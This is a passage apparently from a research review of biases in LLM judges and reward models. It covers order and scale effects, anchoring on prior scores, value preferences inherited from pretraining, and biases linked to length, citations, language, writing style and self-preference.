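These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways, using either the average over rotated score lists or the normal list repeated ten times. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of these changes. With a fixed list at temperature 0, a judge gives an answer nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several answers can tie for first place until averaging over different lists separates them.

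Averaging a judge's scores over different orders improved their correlation with human ratings in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, by at most 0.083, and never reliably reduced it. Three different orders gave about 70% of the gain from ten, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

### The direction, symbols and range of a scale

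Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on a rubric so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", with the criteria unchanged. They converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale and compared them with the originals. They also ran the normal rubric twice to account for variation between identical runs. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score on 90% of items across the two normal runs and on 65% when the numbers were reversed.

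All seven judges in the study were sensitive to the reversal on at least some benchmarks. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement fell by more than two percentage points beyond repeat noise. On SummEval, coherence and relevance were usually the most affected criteria, while consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, was usually the least affected. Coherence was also the task most sensitive to rewording in JudgeSense.

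Comparing judges is harder. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, 0.808 and 0.819, but their repeat agreement was 0.977 and 0.862. Kim and colleagues subtract the first measure from the second and conclude that reversal affected Gemma about four times as much. But this subtraction has the same weakness as ΔJSS, because noise shrinks the measured effect. GPT-5.4's repeat agreement is below the 0.90 minimum that Bellibatlu and colleagues set for interpreting such differences, so its small loss doesn't show that it is less sensitive to direction.

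Averaging the normal and reversed scores raised rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. The comparison was with a single run, so some of the gain may come simply from averaging two scores.

Changing the scale's symbols also changes individual scores. In the peer-reviewed study *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals, and separately changed the order in which the rubric listed the scores. Across four benchmarks, letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, and listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the descending list changed 32% to 46%. These rates include scores that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, which also used temperature 0, judges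 repeated their scores on 64% to 98% of items.

Overall accuracy changed much less. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on one benchmark was 0.567 with the normal rubric and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four altered ones. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional but orderly formats, such as a descending list, and avoiding random ones. Their results support this only weakly. The random list gave GPT-4o its highest correlation, 0.595, and Roman numerals slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation on that benchmark but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.542 to 0.514.

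The range of the scale also affects how closely judges agree with humans. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six judges score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a wider range did not just offer more options. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one group consistently scores higher. Agreement between the average human and the average judge was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

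This is a modest reason to prefer 0–5, but not a general rule, because the 0–10 scale did best on the MT-Bench items, although there were only 25. The choice of scale also mattered more for open-ended work. When the researchers converted each judge's scores to a common range, agreement between scales was above 0.9 for every judge on similarity and toxicity ratings, but on MT-Bench it was as low as 0.479 for Mistral 7B. The judges ran at temperature 1, so part of that disagreement is probably noise.

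### Scores that bunch together

Many judges use only part of the scale. In experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers the top score under the normal rubric, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give 4. This creates the same problem as the very high scores in Yagubyan's experiment.

Judges can also avoid high scores when a high score means something bad. Padolsey suggests that they have learned from material such as five-star reviews that higher is better, and so understate traits such as toxicity. In one of his tests, a judge's average sexism score for an item was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the scale ran from A to E, with A as the most sexist, the equivalent average was 3.17. The letter scale also put the most severe grade first, so the order may have contributed to the difference as well as the change to letters.

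Bunching does the most damage when evaluators average several judges. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, simulated judges whose scores bunched towards the top, middle or bottom of the scale without changing how each judge ranked the answers. A simple average of the judges then explained up to 40% less of the variation in simulated human preferences. Models trained to combine the scores were much less affected.

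### Showing the judge an earlier score

A score elsewhere in the prompt can also bias the judge's score towards it. Li, Dou and colleagues gave judges a reference answer with its score. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. A reference marked 5 did not have this effect, and it produced some of the best agreement with human scores.

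Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what happens when the prompt includes a score from an earlier round of grading. Anchoring is the tendency of a person's estimate to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, had GPT-5.2 produce one fairly good answer to each, and asked eight judges to score the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They used three conditions:

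- **No metadata:** the prompt contained the task, answer and rubric.
- **Revision framing:** the prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- **Prior score shown:** the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The answers never changed, and the earlier scores were random numbers below 4. Each judge graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. The table compares the prior-score condition with no metadata:

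| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
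| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of the seven drops were very small. The largest shifts, measured in standard deviations of each judge's scores, were 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. Scores fell least on code review, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of task.

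Revision framing generally lowered scores less than the full metadata did. The difference between the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the full metadata also added an attempt number.

"Anchoring" may also not be the right name for this effect. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without metadata and 4.36 with it, and an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the judge may have reacted to the earlier failure rather than to the specific score. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher.

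A person marking a revised essay might also reasonably consider an earlier fail, and the prompt presented the random scores as genuine. But an evaluator who asks for a second grade usually wants an independent one.

The researchers tested two remedies on that summary. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step, and in the other, they told it to disregard earlier scores and revision details.

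| Prompt | Score with no metadata | Score with prior score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning to disregard | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither reduced the drop. The warning brought the answer's score with metadata back above the pass mark, but it raised the score without metadata by slightly more. An evaluator who looked only at the scores with metadata might think that the warning had worked.

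The warning worked better on a different task. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a compliance system that sorted marketing messages into three classes, with human labels as the correct answers. For 219 messages that the original classifier had labelled correctly, they showed GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without metadata. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the earlier label. A remedy therefore needs testing on the judge and task it is intended for.

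### Grading, revising and grading again

Many systems have a judge grade an answer, send it back for revision if it fails, and grade the new version. If the prompt for the second grade includes the first, an early mistake can persist. Suppose a judge that saw only the revised answer would give it 4.4. If seeing the earlier failing score lowered the grade by 0.7, the average drop for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the answer would get 3.7 and go back for revision again, and the next prompt would include another failing score. Kapetanovic and colleagues graded fixed texts and didn't run the whole cycle, so they didn't measure how far such errors build up. They also tested only failing earlier scores, so their results don't show whether a high one would make a judge too generous.

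In the compliance system, regrading caught fewer mistakes when the prompt included the earlier verdict. The original classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. An evaluator who treated the second verdict as confirmation would be more confident in a label that the second judge had partly copied from the first.

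The most direct safeguard is to leave earlier scores out of the judge's prompt. The system can still store them and pass the criticism to the model that revises the answer.

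## How training data shape what a judge prefers

Some of a judge's preferences come from its training rather than from the prompt. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, using examples of good replies. To make a reward model, which scores answers, a developer further trains an existing model, called the base model, on preference data, or pairs of answers labeled with the one a rater chose. The reward model's scores can therefore reflect both the base model and the raters' habits.

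### Love, freedom and the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how the base model influences a reward model. They started from a method called exhaustive token search. Because a reward model can score any reply to a prompt, the method uses a question with a one-word answer and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the reply. Sorting the scores shows which tokens the reward model rates highest and lowest.

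In an earlier study, some of the same researchers tested reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To find out whether this difference was general, Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models from the leaderboard of the RewardBench benchmark, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had the models score words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text, rather than the whole vocabulary. One dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships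 ("love", "friends").

When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, so it is unlikely that each group gives high scores to certain words regardless of the question. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

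They were also relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The other dictionary covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and its results were less clear. When the question asked for the best thing, the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for loyalty, authority and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may come from a general tendency to score those words highly rather than from a moral preference.

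This comparison alone can't show that the base model caused the difference. The ten reward models came from several developers with different methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models also had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the split comes from the base models, it should appear before they are trained as reward models. Christian and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the pattern again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

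The researchers then expressed the difference between two models as a reward. In the standard mathematical account of training with a reward model, a model with probabilities π₁ becomes one with probabilities π₂:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply and *r* is the reward. The constant β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and *Z_x* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

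$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Any two models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second.

The raw ratio has a practical fault. Suppose that Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.30. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.7. A meaningless token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ gets 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers solved this by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, *p* for the first model and *q* for the second:

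$$\text{score} = \frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.43 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the measure ranked those ten words at the top.

When Llama 3.2 3B was compared with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every one. The gap generally grew with model size. This may be partly because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer, which raises scores on this measure.

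### How far preference data wear the difference down

Preference training normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater chooses the first:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Christian and colleagues trained reward models this way from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings, and ranked the agency and communion words after every 1,000 steps.

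With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 steps and then stayed about the same. Both models moved towards each other, the Gemma-based one by raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one by raising its scores for communion words such as "families".

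The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. Largely closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

That number doesn't apply to every model. In an additional experiment, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two hadn't closed after 106,000 pairs. On the 77,000-pair dataset, the gap seemed to widen during training. Two reward models from another team still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

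Because the data and settings were the same, this experiment shows that the choice of base model changes a reward model's scores, but not which part of the base model is responsible. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as in pretraining text. The reward models started from instruction-tuned versions, but the split also appears in the pretrained versions, so it arose before instruction tuning. Showing that the text itself is the cause would require pretraining two models that differ only in their text.

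The effect on everyday grading is also uncertain. The training experiments used small models, and all the scores were for one-word answers to unusual questions. The earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer replies, but neither result shows how often Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would pick different winners when grading, say, two answers about careers. Like an order effect, a moderate inherited preference would probably matter most when the answers are close in quality.

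### What a grader can learn from human votes

Preference data record which answer a rater chose but not why. Suppose that the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons in a dataset. A reward model based only on length would fit those votes best by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because the Bradley–Terry formula then predicts a 60% win rate. It would add the same amount even when the extra text was padding. The raters may have chosen longer answers because they contained more information, but the votes alone don't distinguish that from a preference for length itself.

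How much raters favour length varies between datasets. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of votes on answers to scientific questions, all with citations. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons of answers by 23 models, voted on by 102 researchers. ResearchQA provided 169 comparisons between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, voted on by PhD-level annotators. The team then gave the same pairs to four model judges, showing each pair in both orders. Three judges were general models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, was trained specifically to compare answers.

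Features of an answer often go together, since a longer answer usually has more citations. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicts each choice from several features at once. Besides length and the number of citations, these included the amount of content that the other answer lacked and the diversity of the citations. Diversity is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p_i* is the share of citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, and one that cites a single source four times scores 0.

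The table shows how many percentage points the probability of choosing an answer changes for each standard deviation by which that answer exceeds the other on a feature. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Grader | Length, SciArena | Length, ResearchQA | Citation count, SciArena | Citation count, ResearchQA | Citation diversity, SciArena | Citation diversity, ResearchQA |
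|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −1.2 (n.s.) | +21.4 | −3.5 | −6.5 | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 | −2.1 | +0.7 (n.s.) | +7.5 | +7.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +1.5 (n.s.) | +5.2 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 | −0.4 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) | +6.2 | +4.4 (n.s.) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 (n.s.) | +2.0 (n.s.) | −12.8 | −2.3 (n.s.) | +7.0 | +0.3 (n.s.) |

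On SciArena, the human raters had no clear preference for length once the regression accounted for other features, while the three general judges favoured longer answers. On ResearchQA, the raters' preference for length was almost twice as strong as any judge's. An evaluator could conclude that judges overvalue length or that they undervalue it, depending on which dataset they used.

The ResearchQA figure needs some caution. Unlike the SciArena regression, the ResearchQA one did not control for differences in quality between the models that wrote the answers, because it had only two models to compare. If one of them usually wrote longer answers and raters liked it for other reasons, the regression would attribute some of that preference to length.

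Skywork-Critic showed no clear preference for length in either dataset, although its base, Llama 3.1 70B, is closely related to the Llama judge that favoured longer answers by 9 to 10 points. Skywork-Critic's special training may have removed the bias, which would mean that preference training can reduce a bias as well as add one. However, this compares only two finished models, which differ in more than that training.

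On SciArena, Skywork-Critic also penalized large numbers of citations far more than any other judge did. A system that cites heavily would lose more comparisons under this judge than under Gemma, regardless of the quality of its answers. On ResearchQA the effect was small and not significant, but 169 pairs are too few to rule it out.

ResearchQA answers sometimes have in-text citations that don't match the reference list. The human raters, who could open the sources, penalised such mismatches by about 10 points. The mismatches had no clear effect on any of the four judges' scores.

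Hou and colleagues stress that the regression results are correlations. They also ran an experiment on the ResearchQA pairs, changing only the reference list of one answer in each pair. When they replaced the publication years with wrong ones or scrambled the words in the titles, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The judges respond to reference lists, but not in the way that someone checking for errors would. For all four judges, wrong years in the past lowered the preference more than years in the future did, even though a future date is obviously false. Random past years can make the sources look old, which may explain part of the difference.

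Telling the judges to ignore length changed only 1% to 3% of their verdicts on SciArena, too few to remove an effect of 10 points.

### The same answers in different languages

A fairly direct way to test for bias is to keep an answer's content the same and change its language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) did this with RewardBench questions and answers in 23 languages. Four judges scored them from 1 to 5 with a rubric, and four reward models also scored them.

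The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. The reward models' scores followed a similar order, with Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew near the top and English at the bottom. In further tests on two categories of questions, the gap between the highest and lowest language was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.7 and 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B.

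Pairwise tests hardly detect a judge's tendency to score some languages higher than others, because adding half a point to every Hindi answer doesn't change which of two Hindi answers wins. The problem appears when an evaluator applies one pass mark to every language. On safety questions, a Llama-based reward model from Skywork chose the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. With a single pass mark, it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

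Translation could account for some of the differences. The judges' rubric was in the same language as the answers, so its wording changed too. Rubric wording can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models had no rubric and showed much the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional and human-checked, but a faithful translation can still be more formal or polished than the original. English was the only language with original text, which might help explain its low scores from the reward models, but the French and Italian answers were translations and also scored low.

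The researchers compared the scores with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough measure of how much training text exists. For the reward models the rank correlation was −0.81, so languages with less text generally received higher scores. This doesn't establish that training data cause the bias, because languages with little text online also tend to differ from English in their script and in how a model splits them into tokens. Showing the cause would require training otherwise identical judges on different amounts of text in a language such as Hindi.

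Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge gives higher scores when it is less certain. They measured uncertainty as the total negative log-likelihood of an answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

This adds up how improbable each token *t_j* is under the base model, given the instruction *c* and the tokens before it. Languages with a higher average total received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

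The total also depends on the number of tokens. It varied by a factor of 2.6 between languages, while the average per token was nearly the same in all of them, so a preference for longer sequences of tokens could produce the same correlation. Other measures do support the role of uncertainty. For example, when the researchers sampled five judgments of each answer from two of the judges, languages with more disagreement among the five had higher scores.

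Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the score differences between languages, since language still helped predict the score after the regression accounted for NLL. Within a single language, the relationship between NLL and score was often reversed. In the two chat categories, answers with a higher NLL usually scored lower than other answers in the same language.

A simple correction is to subtract each language's average bias, which amounts to setting a separate pass mark for each language. This reduced the differences in acceptance rates between languages by 61% on average. But someone can exploit it by mixing languages. When researchers put Hindi content inside English text, a language-detection program labelled 44% of the mixtures as English. The Skywork reward model scores English lower, so English has a lower pass mark, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

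Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied how consistently judges grade across languages rather than which languages score higher. They gave five judges the same items in several languages (25 languages in total across five tasks) and kept the instructions in English. Every answer was the correct one from an existing dataset, so a perfect judge would always reply "correct". They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.54.

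These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. Kappa falls when nearly all the labels are the same, as they should have been here. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 passed 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a summarisation task where it passed only 66% of the correct answers and its verdicts matched about 79% of the time. The accuracy figures are therefore more informative. On mathematics questions, the judges passed between 56% and 85% of correct answers. The lowest figure came from Aya Expanse, which its developer had trained specifically for multilingual use.

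### Writing style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, kept the language the same and varied the style. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions in each of three subjects: mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language and once imitating the phrasing of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

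Both judges still gave the rewritten essays lower scores:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Mathematics and programming scores barely changed. Only one of the twelve comparisons in those subjects was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. With twelve tests, one significant result could easily occur by chance. Scores in these subjects probably changed less than essay scores because a judge can check a calculation or a program directly, whereas an essay's quality is harder to separate from its wording.

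The experiment has the same difficulty, because a casual rewrite can make an argument less precise even if its main points stay the same. The researchers assigned one human score to each question, not to each version, so their results don't show whether people following the same instructions would also have marked the rewritten essays down. The researchers also wrote the answers rather than collecting them from students.

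Jadhav and colleagues propose that the penalty comes from training data, because models learn from large amounts of formal text and may associate informal language with low-quality posts. The similar pattern in models from Meta and Alibaba fits this idea. The experiment provides evidence that rewriting an essay changes its score, but it didn't test whether training data causes the change.

Their results seem to conflict with the results on languages, where unfamiliar text received higher scores, but the two experiments changed different things. A Hindi answer can be ordinary Hindi, while an English essay with non-native phrasing is unusual English. In Zhou and colleagues' data, less predictable languages had higher average scores, but less predictable chat answers within a language usually scored lower. A judge could therefore be lenient towards a whole language and still penalise unusual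 writing in it. A preference for predictable text within a language would also favour answers that the judge wrote itself.

None of the three rewrites was in a dialect. A dialect such as African American English has its own consistent grammar, so the penalties for slang and random mistakes don't show how these judges would grade it.

### First languages and student background

In real essays, a writer's background and the quality of the writing vary together. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) studied 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. Gayed fine-tuned the judge, Gemma 3 27B, on 480 other TOEFL essays with human scores. ETS, which runs the test, had placed each of the 12,100 essays in a low, medium or high band.

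Within each band, the judge gave higher scores to native speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish than to native speakers of Japanese, Korean or Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the two groups' averages differed by about 0.2 points in the low band and about 0.3 in each of the other bands. This tendency makes the judge's accuracy for a group vary by band. It correctly placed 86% of the German speakers' high-band essays but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. In the medium band, it correctly placed 64% of the German speakers' essays and 92% of the Japanese speakers'.

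This could be bias or a real difference in quality that the bands hide. The high band covers scores from 4.0 to 5.0. If German speakers' essays in that band are mostly close to 5.0 and Japanese speakers' mostly close to 4.0, an accurate judge would score them differently. Gayed couldn't tell which explanation was right because ETS published only the bands.

The published figures offer a clue. The offset in this table is the average amount by which the judge's scores for a group differ from those for other essays in the same band, in standard deviations:

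| First language | Essays that ETS rated high | Offset | Essays in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 26 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 13 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 56 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 30 |
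| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 50 |

The groups with more high-rated essays almost always have a higher offset, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Real differences in quality would produce this pattern, because a stronger group will tend to have more essays near the top of every band. The offset for Hindi speakers also fits this pattern better than it fits a simple preference for European languages. The correlation doesn't rule out bias, because the human raters and the judge could both favour the same features of writing.

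Gayed also checked whether the judge favoured groups that were common in its fine-tuning data, and found no sign that it did. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the fine-tuning essays, but their offsets had opposite signs. The check covered only the number of essays from each group, not the scores raters gave them, so the judge could still have learned a preference from the raters.

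A judge might also respond to a writer's background even when no one mentions it. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the student's gender, guess whether they were a native English speaker, and score the essay. When it gave a definite answer about first language, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the essay topic. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

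Recognising a student as non-native did not necessarily cause the errors, because the essays that are easiest to identify probably have more unusual phrasing, which could make them harder to score anyway. Five of the six topics also had only 26 to 60 non-native speakers each. At least 92% of the writers on those topics were native speakers, so a program that always guessed "native" would be right for nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language.

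The evidence on race is less direct. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Litman and colleagues that found different biases by race, gender and socioeconomic status in three automated essay scorers, but real essays again make it hard to separate a writer's background from the essay's quality. Audits that change only a person's name avoid this problem. Jadhav and colleagues describe audits in which names associated with minority groups changed the advice models gave or how they ranked job applicants. But advice and hiring are different tasks from grading. A direct test would give a judge identical essays and change only the student's stated race.

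## Favouring its own answers and those of related models

Benchmarks often use a strong model as the judge while also evaluating that model or a related one. The judge may then show self-preference, grading its own answers higher than their quality warrants, or family preference, doing the same for other models from its developer.

A judge's bias towards its own answers or those of related models is hard to measure, because those answers may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the other seven judges also ranked those answers highly, at about second out of eight on average. Qwen3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, and the other judges ranked them lower still. Win rate alone would therefore suggest that Claude Opus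 5 is extremely biased towards its own answers and that Qwen3.8 27B is not.

Hard questions can also make a judge look biased towards its own answers. Suppose a model answers $295 to the bookstore question and later has to compare that answer with the correct $280. If it can't work out the total, it may guess, and it would then pick its own answer half the time. A researcher who counted such votes would report that the judge favours its own wrong answers 50% of the time, even if authorship had no effect on its choice.

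### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues dealt with quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from 2026 each answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical platform. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authors hidden and the order shuffled. For model *j*, the bias on one question is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

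where *r_kj* is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer and 1 is the best rank. A value of 2 means that the judge placed its own answer two positions higher than the other seven judges did on average.

The published biases and win rates also determine the average ranks:

| Judge | Own answer, ranked by itself | Own answer, ranked by the others | Bias | Win rate of own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
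| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. When the researchers removed the grading criteria for a sample of 100 questions, the average was 1.26. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the average ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the conversation's length.

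The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second, so its bias could hardly have been larger than 0.97, and that figure isn't evidence that it is a fairer judge than Gemini 3.7 Flash. Using ranks also inflates the measured biases. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, it pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. If all the judges started from a common ranking, an average bias of 1.22 would correspond to each judge moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

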